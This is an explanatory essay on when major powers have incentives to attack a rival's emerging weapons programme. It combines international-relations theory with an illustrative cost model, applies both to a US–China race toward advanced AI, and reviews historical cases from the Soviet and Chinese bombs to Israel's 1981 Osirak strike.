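# Mutual Trust Between Major Powers and the Incentive to Attack a Rival's Weapons Programme

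## What is a preventive attack, and what does trust between rivals mean?

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The hardest cases involve two powerful states and a weapon that does not exist yet. Suppose state A's intelligence service reports that state B may be two years from finishing a weapon that A could not counter. B is not mobilising and has made no threat. Its leaders say, perhaps truthfully, that they want the weapon only for their own protection. A can strike the programme now, while it is still vulnerable, or it can wait and accept whatever B chooses to do once the weapon works.

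This situation can end in war even if neither government wants one. Scholars of international relations have explained fairly precisely why, and their explanation bears on what A would have to believe about B, or be able to observe, before A thought it was safe to wait.

### Prevention, preemption and the size of the attack

A preventive attack targets a threat that a rival might pose later, whereas a preemptive attack targets a rival that the attacker believes is about to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War of Fog* gives the usual examples. Israel's attack in 1967 was preemptive because the Arab forces it hit had drawn up for battle. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was preventive because it aimed at a threat the United States might pose in the future. The distinction matters legally because the case for striking first in self-defence is much stronger when the threat is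 clear and imminent. Officials in the George W. Bush administration, however, saw no real difference between the two.

The US Department of Defense defines a preventive war as one "initiated in the belief that military conflict, while not imminent, is inevitable" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Preemptive war*). This definition is too narrow for the opening scene, because A might be sure that B will never invade and still want to destroy the weapon, which would let B dictate terms in every later dispute. This motive is central to the political scientist James Fearon's account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the weakening state fears a bad peace and need not expect an invasion. Fearon also thinks that preventive motives have mattered more in history than preemptive ones. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every great-power war between 1848 and 1918 began as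 a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks that preventive fears made Berlin readier to gamble in 1914, but that they probably needed other causes to produce a war.

People who talk of "preempting" a weapons programme nearly always mean prevention, since an unfinished weapon cannot pose an imminent threat of attack. Writing on AI often uses the term in this loose way. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls an attack on a superintelligence project "preemptive" because it would come before the project is complete. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and also uses the term "pre-emptive war". The choice of word matters because it lends a strike on a laboratory the stronger legal and moral standing of self-defence against an army on the border.

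Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces both preventive and preemptive attacks to large, rapid shifts in power. In the preventive case, the shift comes from B growing stronger over months or years. In the preemptive case, A causes the shift by waiting, because this gives B the chance to strike first.

A preventive attack can be large or small. A general war pits the two states' armed forces against each other. An attack on a weapons programme has a narrower aim, and might be a bombing raid on a factory, sabotage by insiders, or a cyber operation that wrecks equipment or data. *The Purposes of Arms Control* is concerned with this narrower kind of attack when it raises the question of "preventive military action" against North Korea's nuclear capability. Katzke and Futerman point out that having small options may make an attack more likely, because the attacker can hope that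 the victim will not answer a cyber or conventional strike with nuclear weapons. That hope may be wrong, because the victim decides how large the reply will be.

### Why B's promise does not settle A's fear

Part of A's trouble is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with ordinary life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that British naval superiority posed no danger to Germany, since no victory at sea would bring a British army closer to Berlin. Germans saw a fleet that could seize their colonies and cut off their trade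 in any quarrel, and it was a threat to them whether or not anyone in London intended it. Still, Jervis does not treat the episode as pure misunderstanding, because the navy that Germany then built really was directed against Britain.

The same thing happens to B in the opening scene. B may want its weapon only for protection, but the weapon still makes A less safe. If A then prepares to strike the programme, B has a new reason to speed up the work and hide it.

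Fearon argues that better information about motives would not be enough to remove the incentive for a preventive attack. He describes a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself today not to use greater power tomorrow. He assumes that both sides know each other's motives perfectly and that neither is greedy for conquest. His example is Russia before 1914. German and Austrian leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what Russia would do with it in the Balkans, where a bolder pro-Slav policy could break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack. But a stronger Russia could have pushed somewhat harder in the Balkans, and would have done so because Austria would have had to put up with it. Everyone could see this in advance, so in Fearon's view the promise was not worth proposing.

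In a hypothetical example using Powell's version of the model, A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 20 percent chance once B has the weapon. Fighting destroys a fifth of what the two states are contesting, and the winner takes the rest.

- War today is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the stakes to A, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A permanent even split would suit both of them better.
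- Once the weapon works, B could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war, so it will no longer settle for half. A can count on keeping only 0.36.
- If A cares enough about the long run, it fights now for 0.48 and does not wait for 0.36, even if B offers it everything in the meantime.

When states are patient, Powell's condition for this breakdown is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the shift in the chance of victory and *d* is the share of the stakes that war destroys. Here the left side is 0.32 and *d* is 0.2, so the peace fails. If war destroyed 30 percent of the stakes, the left side would be 0.28, which is less than 0.3, and A would wait. The model treats war as a single all-or-nothing contest, which a raid on a laboratory is not. A raid may be more tempting than a war because it looks far less destructive, though the temptation is weaker if the raid may only delay the rival's programme.

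If B's leaders sincerely promise never to exploit the weapon, A's first difficulty is that insincere leaders would say the same thing. Fearon shows that when leaders lose nothing by making an announcement, it doesn't change the risk of war, because the listener has no reason to act on it. His proof concerns threats to fight, but the reasoning also applies to promises of restraint. Germany discounted a true warning in this way during the July crisis of 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Berlin had already predicted some bluster from St. Petersburg.

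Even if A knew the promise was honest, it would still have to consider who will govern B in ten years. Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors or their own later selves. The Russian example shows that the promise can lapse even if B's government stays the same. The weapon changes B's interests, and B's leaders will decide whether to keep the promise after they have the weapon.

Fearon argues that a rising state may have good reason to give up or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so removes the motive for attacking it. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains, as an example. The equivalent for a weapons programme is a limit on the programme itself. If A can tell whether B is keeping to the limit, A needs less trust in B than it would to rely on a promise about how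 B will behave after the programme succeeds.

### Trust, goodwill and verification

The political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as the belief that it "prefers to exploit one's cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*). Applied to weapons programmes, this means that A trusts B to the extent that A believes B would prefer mutual restraint to advancing its own programme while A holds back.

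Trust is a belief, so it comes in degrees, and how much A needs depends on what it stands to lose and gain by holding back. Suppose that, compared with acting now, being cheated would hurt A nine times as much as mutual restraint would help it. A must then be at least 90 percent sure that B will reciprocate for restraint to be worth the risk. If the loss and the gain are equal, 50 percent is enough. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) sets out when gestures that require sacrifice can build trust.

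Trust in this sense has little to do with goodwill. B's leaders may despise A's government and still prefer mutual restraint, because a race is expensive or because the weapon frightens them too. A friendly posture is also weak evidence of trustworthiness. States sometimes enter arms-control talks to gain a military advantage over the other party, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out, though observers often take such talks as a sign that the two states are becoming more cooperative.

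The commitment problem limits what trust can do. A may be right that B prefers mutual restraint today, while neither has the weapon. But to wait on trust alone, A must also believe that B will still prefer restraint once it has the weapon, and the evidence for that is necessarily thin.

Confidence based on verification is a belief, based on evidence, about what B is doing. A can hold it even while assuming the worst about B's intentions. Transparency is the openness of a state's activities to outside view. Verification is the work of collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Katzke and Futerman use "verification regime" to mean the set of mechanisms for verifying a ban on superintelligence projects. Inspection is one way to collect such evidence, in which outsiders visit a site and examine it under agreed rules. A confidence-building measure is a limited step,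 such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting arms.

A state can feel secure with very little trust if it can see what its rival is doing and has time to respond. As Jervis explains, a state that can survive being cheated does not have to act on a guess about what its rival will do. It can let the rival move first instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of menace. He contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions plain. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other states' affairs.

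Americans who argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how vulnerable a Soviet lead would leave the United States. Opponents believed the country's margin of safety was wide enough to withstand such a lead. Advocates thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two sides could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions and still reached opposite conclusions. Jervis adds that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

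In the opening scene, A is assumed to have no effective response once B's weapon works. Verification therefore helps A only if it gives timely warning, meaning that it detects a violation early enough for A to respond effectively. An inspector's report that arrives a month after B has finished the weapon would confirm A's fears but would not make A safer.

### Why advanced AI is now the main case

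Much of the recent writing on preventive attack concerns advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The rivals are chiefly the United States and China. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection to which Fearon contributed, debates whether the worst danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI its first priority, whatever course the technology takes.

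Katzke and Futerman explain why AI fits the theory so well. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence say that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. To be decisive against a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to undermine that power's ability to retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival that believes the advocates therefore has a strong reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. This conclusion assumes that states care mainly about survival. It does not follow if Washington or Beijing has different preferences, which is the question Kydd raises.

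They also concede that the argument depends on a sudden leap in capability. If AI improved military power gradually, rivals could roughly keep pace through projects of their own and would face no single deadline.

Leaders' beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI) may matter as much as the facts. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, sets out the variables that create pressure for preventive action. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first mover's lead will last. According to a RAND summary that Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) reproduces in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might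 make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from running great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

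## When does attacking a rival's programme look better than waiting?

State A from the opening scene can attack now or wait, and both options are bad. If A attacks, it will certainly lose something and may leave much of B's programme intact. By waiting, A loses nothing if B fails, or if B succeeds and leaves A alone, but otherwise it may lose far more than it would have by attacking. A therefore has to judge how likely the bad outcome is, and how likely A is to find out in time to act.

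A small illustrative model makes the comparison between attacking and waiting exact. Its numbers are made up, and no government could measure most of them in a real crisis, but it shows how much warning A would need and why the answer changes with A's view of B.

### The cost of each choice

The model has five quantities:

- *r* is the chance that B, left alone, completes the weapon and exploits it against A.
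- *L* is the loss to A if B does so.
- *d* is the share of that loss that an attack averts. (Powell uses the same letter for something else, the share of the stakes that war destroys.)
- *C* is what the attack costs A, including B's retaliation.
- *w* is the chance that A gets timely warning if it waits.

If A attacks now, it loses *C* for certain. The attack removes only part of the danger, so A still faces an expected loss of *r(1 − d)L*. Its total expected loss is *C + r(1 − d)L*.

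If A waits, it loses nothing unless B completes and exploits the weapon. If B does so and A gets no warning, A suffers the full loss *L*. If A does get warning, it attacks at that point, which reduces the loss by *dL* but adds *C*. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *r[L − w(dL − C)]*.

Attacking now is cheaper only if

*C < r[(1 − w)dL + wC]*.

The right-hand side is what A gives up by waiting. If B is dangerous and no warning comes, A misses the chance to save *dL*. If B is dangerous and a warning comes, A ends up attacking anyway. A gains from waiting when B turns out not to be dangerous, because then it never has to attack.

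Suppose *L* is 100, *d* is 0.6 and *C* is 15, so an attack costs 15 and can save 60. A's expected costs are then as follows.

| | *r* = 0.35 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 29 | 43 |
| Wait, with no chance of warning | 35 | 70 |
| Wait, with a 50 percent chance of warning | 27.1 | 54.3 |
| Wait, with a 90 percent chance of warning | 20.8 | 41.7 |

At *r* = 0.35, about a 38 percent chance of warning is enough to remove the incentive to attack, but at *r* = 0.7 the chance must be about 86 percent. An intelligence service that catches half of all dangerous breakouts in time would therefore be good enough at the lower value but fall far short at the higher one.

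If A has no chance of being warned, it should wait only if *r* is below 25 percent. If A is certain to be warned, it should wait however dangerous B looks, as long as B might prove harmless. The model leaves out false alarms, which would make waiting less attractive because A would sometimes attack a programme that posed no threat.

Trust affects *r*, the chance that B finishes the weapon and then exploits it. Say B is 70 percent likely to finish. If A thinks B is 50 percent likely to exploit the finished weapon, *r* is 0.35. If A is sure that B would exploit it, *r* is 0.7. The programme is the same in both cases, but A's distrust raises the warning it needs from 38 to 86 percent. An agreed limit on the programme lowers *r* by making B less likely to finish.

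*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how American policymakers might lower foreign governments' estimate of the danger from American AI. Rivals might stay below the threshold for preventive war if they became more confident, even without being certain, that the United States would not trample them. In the example, lowering *r* from 0.35 to 0.24 would be enough even if A had no chance of warning. The paper presents restraint only as one option worth weighing against others. Restraint also has to overcome the commitment problem, since rivals would be judging what Washington will do once it is stronger.

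### If a later attack would work less well

All these figures rest on the assumption that an attack after warning would work as well as an attack today and bring A no greater losses. That is often doubtful, because while A waits, B may disperse its equipment, strengthen its defences or finish enough of the weapon to retaliate with it.

Let *d₂* and *C₂* be the effectiveness and cost of the later attack. A now breaks even when the chance of warning is *(dL − C/r) / (d₂L − C₂)*. The numerator is unchanged and the denominator is smaller, so the break-even chance is higher.

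If a later attack would avert only 40 percent of the loss, A needs a warning chance of about 69 percent at *r* = 0.35, compared with 38 percent before. At *r* = 0.7 the formula gives 154 percent, so no amount of warning would make waiting better. If the later attack still averts 60 percent of the loss but its cost doubles to 30, the required chance is 57 percent at *r* = 0.35 and 129 percent at *r* = 0.7. If it averts only 40 percent and also costs 30, A prefers to attack now even at *r* = 0.35. Once the later attack costs more than it saves, warning has no value, because A would not act on it.

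AI programmes may fit this pattern. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), rivals can probably see and sabotage each other's leading projects fairly easily at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. A government that expected such a change would have a reason to act early.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is more sceptical about what an attack could achieve even today, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The two judgements are compatible, since interrupting one training run is much easier than destroying an industry. But an interrupted run can start again, so an attack that delays the rival by only a few months has a low *d*, unless A can use those months to catch up or negotiate.

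### Six conditions for waiting

If A trusts B a great deal, or if the consequences of an attack would be ruinous for A, A will wait without any special arrangements. The choice is harder when two states suspect each other and each could seriously damage the other's programme. Waiting would then have to satisfy six conditions. B has to be satisfied too, because it is making the same calculation about A.

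1. Each side must have a good chance of timely warning. No single figure counts as good, because the required chance rises with *r*. A verification system that satisfied two moderately suspicious governments could fail after a political crisis even though the inspectors were doing exactly the same work.

2. A response must still be possible after waiting. Here the model's later attack stands in for a wider set of responses. If A could restart its own programme, or field a countermeasure, at a cost of 15 and avert 60 percent of the loss, the sums would come out the same and nobody would have to bomb anything. The "rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller includes developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, which would give the United States a response of this kind and would also reduce *L*.

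3. Inspection must not make attack easier. Suppose that *r* is 0.35 and that A starts with a 40 percent chance of warning, just enough for it to wait. Inspectors then raise the chance to 50 percent, but their reports also show A where B's critical equipment is, and an attack would now avert 80 percent of the loss and not 60. The required warning chance rises to 57 percent. A knows more about B than it did before, and attacking has become the cheaper option.

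4. Limits must cost each side less than racing. Real states have a third option that the model leaves out, which is to build the weapon themselves as fast as they can. Racing costs money and may invite an attack, and *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly in an effort to keep pace with the United States. Limits cost something as well, including lost income and intrusive visits. At *r* = 0.35 and a 50 percent warning chance, waiting beats attacking by less than two units. If A had to give up three units of income under the agreement, attacking would look better again.

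5. The arrangement must last through changes of government. Small yearly risks add up: a steady 4 percent chance each year that B breaks out and exploits the weapon comes to about one in three over a decade. There is also a danger before the arrangement ends. If A expects B's next leaders to expel the inspectors, it has to compare an attack today with a future in which it gets no warning. At *r* = 0.35 this means a cost of 29 against a cost of 35, and A may attack while the inspectors are still in place.

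6. Verification must cover secret sites, private firms and third states. What matters to A is the chance of warning about the whole danger, wherever it comes from. If inspectors watch the places where 60 percent of the danger lies, and give timely warning nine times out of ten there, A's overall chance is only 54 percent. At *r* = 0.7, where A needs 86 percent, even faultless inspection would have to reach nearly all of B's relevant work. B might place some of that work with a company or an ally, and a third state might build the weapon on its own account while A and B watch each other.

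These conditions can conflict. Wider coverage improves warning, but it also tells each side more about where to strike. Dispersing a programme makes it harder to attack but also harder to inspect. If a limit is strict enough to leave a long interval before B could finish the weapon, B may find it so burdensome that it would rather risk a race.

### Secrecy and the timing of attacks

The illustrative model takes *r* as given, but a real rival decides whether to build, based partly on its guess about what the other side can see. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, put this decision at the centre of their theory. They criticise earlier accounts of preventive war, which usually attribute shifts in power to one economy growing faster than another. They argue that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in arms, which a state can reconsider.

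Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if the investment is perfectly visible, because the rising state, B, knows that trying to arm would bring an attack and so does not invest. In the illustrative model, by contrast, certain warning only lets A postpone the attack until it is needed. Debs and Monteiro's result requires a believable threat, but not goodwill on either side. If everybody can see that A would never attack, B can arm openly without fearing an attack.

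Without that visibility, the rising state, B, may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival, A, with a finished weapon. A knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Poor warning therefore harms A both by making a breakout harder to catch and by making B more likely to attempt one. In the numerical example, a 50 percent chance of warning is enough if *r* stays at 0.35, but far too low if B's temptation raises *r* to 0.7. Poor warning also harms an innocent B, because A cannot tell it apart from a B that is hiding a programme.

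The theory fits AI imperfectly. A data centre has both civilian and military uses, and A may be able to see every stage of its construction without learning what B will do with it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". If that is right, the threat that keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's theory would be weak during much of an AI programme, even with excellent transparency.

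In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model when an attack comes. One state can invest in nuclear weapons, and the other imperfectly observes its efforts and progress over time. If no deal is available, the observing state tolerates the programme while completion seems distant and attacks when it seems near. The programme advances at random times, and the other side also finds out at random times, so some weapons arrive as a surprise, some suspected advances cause a crisis, and some wars may be mistakes.

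The loss that drives these decisions can be a worse settlement rather than a military defeat. Bas and Coe prove in their online appendix that no war occurs in the model after the rising state has its weapon. Instead, the other state offers its rival terms good enough to make peace as attractive as fighting. A settlement of this kind left A with 0.36 of the stakes in the earlier example based on Powell. People who expect superintelligence to give its owner total dominance assume a much larger *L*, and Bas and Coe's nuclear cases do not test whether they are right.

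The historical record gives the timing argument some support. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases and found that peacetime attacks were rare even when estimates put success less than four years away. They occurred in about 6 percent of those cases, compared with 1.9 percent when success looked more distant. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider attacking when they believed that success was near. These findings link estimates to attacks but don't prove that the estimates caused them.

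Bas and Coe conclude that better monitoring may encourage proliferation. It is more likely to detect a programme that has made progress, which should discourage B. But it is also more likely to show that a programme has made little progress so far. A then relaxes, and B gets a chance to advance before A looks again. Chicago Policy Review describes the effect as fewer preventive wars and more successful weapons programmes.

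That seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro, for whom transparency prevents both the weapon and the war. The models differ in what provokes the attack. In Debs and Monteiro's transparent case, B expects an attack if it invests at all. In Bas and Coe's model, A tolerates the investment and attacks only when B seems close to success, so B can reasonably begin and hope to get lucky. A state that wants monitoring to discourage a programme, not just reassure itself, therefore has to decide in advance which step it will respond to. This is a serious problem for AI. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack, and intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war.

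In later work on negotiated limits, Bas and Coe find that states can make a deal only where costly conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. Early deals are backed by sanctions, while late deals are backed by the threat of immediate conflict and have to offer the rising state more. A state that expects a generous late offer will turn down a modest early one and keep building. This makes it harder to meet the condition that limits be preferable to racing, because B may compare an early limit with the better deal it hopes to get later.

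Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* questions the usual assumption that states know in advance how power will shift. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than models without this uncertainty predict. Debs and Monteiro study uncertainty about whether a rival is secretly arming. A government looking at a foreign AI programme is likely to face both kinds. It may hold off because it doesn't know how powerful the finished system would be, but suspecting that the most important work is hidden would give it a reason to strike.

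### Preventive attack over advanced AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025) address the AI case most directly, in the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask what the political consequences would be if rapid progress towards AGI continued, and take no position on how to build it. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* is a later version of the paper.

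Import AI quotes the framework's four key variables: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and leaders' belief that conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes coercion as well as war, since a stronger rival might make excessive demands without going to war. The variables correspond roughly to quantities in the illustrative model. The size of the shift affects *L* and its speed affects *w*, because a sudden shift leaves less time for a warning to be useful. Effectiveness corresponds to *d*, costs to *C*, and the belief that conflict is inevitable to the exploitation part of *r*.

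For AI, the incentive to attack depends heavily on how quickly new capabilities spread through an economy and its armed forces. Slow diffusion lowers the pressure to attack, according to Import AI, and gradual progress has a similar effect in Katzke and Futerman's argument. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, could change the military balance too quickly for a rival to catch up.

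Burdette and Demelash compare three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. On their analysis, a leader that has already built AGI is more tempted to attack than a state that is behind and wants to stop the leader from finishing, although much of the worry about preventive attack concerns the state that is behind.

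One possible reason, in the illustrative model, is that a state with AGI might be able to use it to find and disable a rival's programme, which would raise *d*, and to defend itself against retaliation, which would lower *C*. A state that is behind has neither advantage. Any agreement would therefore have to reassure the weaker side that the leader will not exploit its advantage, and also make the leader feel safe while its rival catches up.

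Leaders can only estimate these quantities, and their estimates can be badly wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since they have no experience of it and little concrete evidence. Such leaders would put *r* or *L* near zero and feel no pressure to attack, but they may also be slow to arrange inspections or limits while there is plenty of time. According to the paper, their attitude could change if a rival's systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The United States or China might then risk nuclear war to avoid falling decisively behind, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

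Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI policy. Explaining how powerful AGI might be could make leaders readier to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Clark notes that most people would call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he does not think this settles the matter. The theory gives some support for informing leaders early, because those who learn of the danger late would have less time to develop the warning capabilities and other responses that make waiting tolerable.

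Burdette and Demelash think leaders would attack only if they believed both that AGI would be powerful and that force could prevent the shift without setting off a general war that might destroy them anyway. The second condition is hard to meet between nuclear-armed states. In the numerical example, if retaliation raised *C* above 42, A would wait at *r* = 0.7 even with no chance of warning.

One remedy that Import AI quotes from their paper is resilience. If AGI depends on very large computing facilities, a state could invest in "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that an attack on a few sites would not stop its programme. If this work cuts the effectiveness of any attack in the illustrative model from 60 to 40 percent, A has no reason to attack at *r* = 0.35 once the work is complete, even without warning. At *r* = 0.7, the warning A needs falls from 86 to 74 percent.

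The period when B is still hardening its sites is more dangerous, because A can choose between a 60 percent effective attack now and a 40 percent effective attack later. In the earlier calculation, this choice raises the warning A needs to 69 percent at *r* = 0.35, and at *r* = 0.7 no warning is enough. B could reduce the danger by hardening its sites before its programme looks threatening, or by agreeing to limits that hold the programme back until the hardening is done.

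## What have major powers done when a rival neared a decisive weapon?

Real governments have faced A's choice. Since 1945 the leaders of one major power have discussed attacking another's nuclear programme at least three times: the United States over the Soviet Union, the United States over China, and the Soviet Union over China. None of these discussions led to an attack. Israel and the United States have, however, attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker states, and the most recent of those attacks led to a war that was still unresolved in November 2026.

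### The United States and the Soviet bomb

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and some Americans wanted to preserve the monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project that built the first atomic bombs, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make such weapons before that country became a threat.

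President Harry Truman's administration never came close to attacking the Soviet nuclear programme, partly because its intelligence agencies thought there was plenty of time. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb in mid-1953. American aircraft had by then picked up radioactive debris from the test, but this warning came only after the Soviet Union had the bomb. An attack also looked unpromising. The American stockpile was small in the late 1940s, planners knew little about where the Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response.

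The Soviet atomic test made advocates of preventive war more outspoken. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Shortly afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

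The government's secret reasoning was more practical. NSC 68, the strategy paper that officials drafted for Truman in April 1950, includes the moral objection but also questions whether an attack would work. According to the paper, an attack would do great damage without making the Soviet leadership give in, and Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. In the illustrative model, this is a low *d* and a very high *C*.

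President Dwight Eisenhower reopened the question of preventive war in 1953 and 1954, when hydrogen bombs were about to make a future Soviet attack far worse. A study group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war while the United States still had the advantage. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and his formal security policy soon ruled out preventive war. There were both moral and military arguments against it, so it is hard to say which led to the decision.

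### The United States and the Chinese bomb

American leaders went further with China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs their planning against China's nuclear programme from declassified documents. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the research institute where Burr and Richelson worked, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary raids, and his aides discussed preventive military action with senior officials from Taiwan. In January 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the minds of the highest authority.

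That July Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Burr and Richelson think he wanted to explore joint political and, if necessary, military measures, while Lawrence Freedman argues that he had nothing specific in mind and was not really pressing for a strike. Khrushchev showed no interest.

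State Department analysts were calmer than the White House. The National Security Archive reports that in October 1963 they concluded a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. They expected it to do little more. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes their argument that the United States could go on responding to aggression in Asia as before, because even intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. The analysts expected China to probe borders and support revolutionary wars much as before, and they recommended no change of policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably.

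The Diplomat's title probably gives the study too much credit. President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided in September 1964 that they would prefer a Chinese test to an unprovoked American attack. They kept the option open in case fighting with China broke out for other reasons, and Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, again without success, so the lack of a partner mattered too. But the decision does seem to have depended on the quantity in the model that the study addressed, *L*, the loss to the United States from a Chinese bomb. The analysts argued that *L* was small, not that China was friendly or that inspectors would give warning.

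China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Despite the huge intelligence effort that Burr and Richelson describe, American analysts had estimated in August that a test before the end of the year was unlikely. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese one used enriched uranium.

### The Soviet threats to China in 1969

In 1964 the Soviet Union refused to join an attack on China's nuclear programme, but five years later its own officials hinted that it might launch one. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. In August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the security services, discussed such an attack in a London newspaper.

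It remains unclear whether the Soviet leadership was planning an attack or trying to frighten China into negotiating over the border. If it wanted negotiations, the threats worked, since the two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September and formal talks began in October. By then, Chinese leaders were so afraid of a surprise attack that many had left the capital.

Soviet leaders had several reasons to stop at threats. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and the Soviets could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. A raid might have started a long war against a country with a vast population. The Nixon administration also let Moscow know that it would not welcome an attack. China had already built its first weapon, so this case concerns the growth of a small arsenal more than a race to build a first bomb.

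### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. He wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over the city.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had been visiting the site. Begin's government did not trust them to catch a diversion of nuclear material to weapons. One inspector, Roger Richter, resigned and told a US Senate committee that Iraq could make plutonium there without the agency noticing. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

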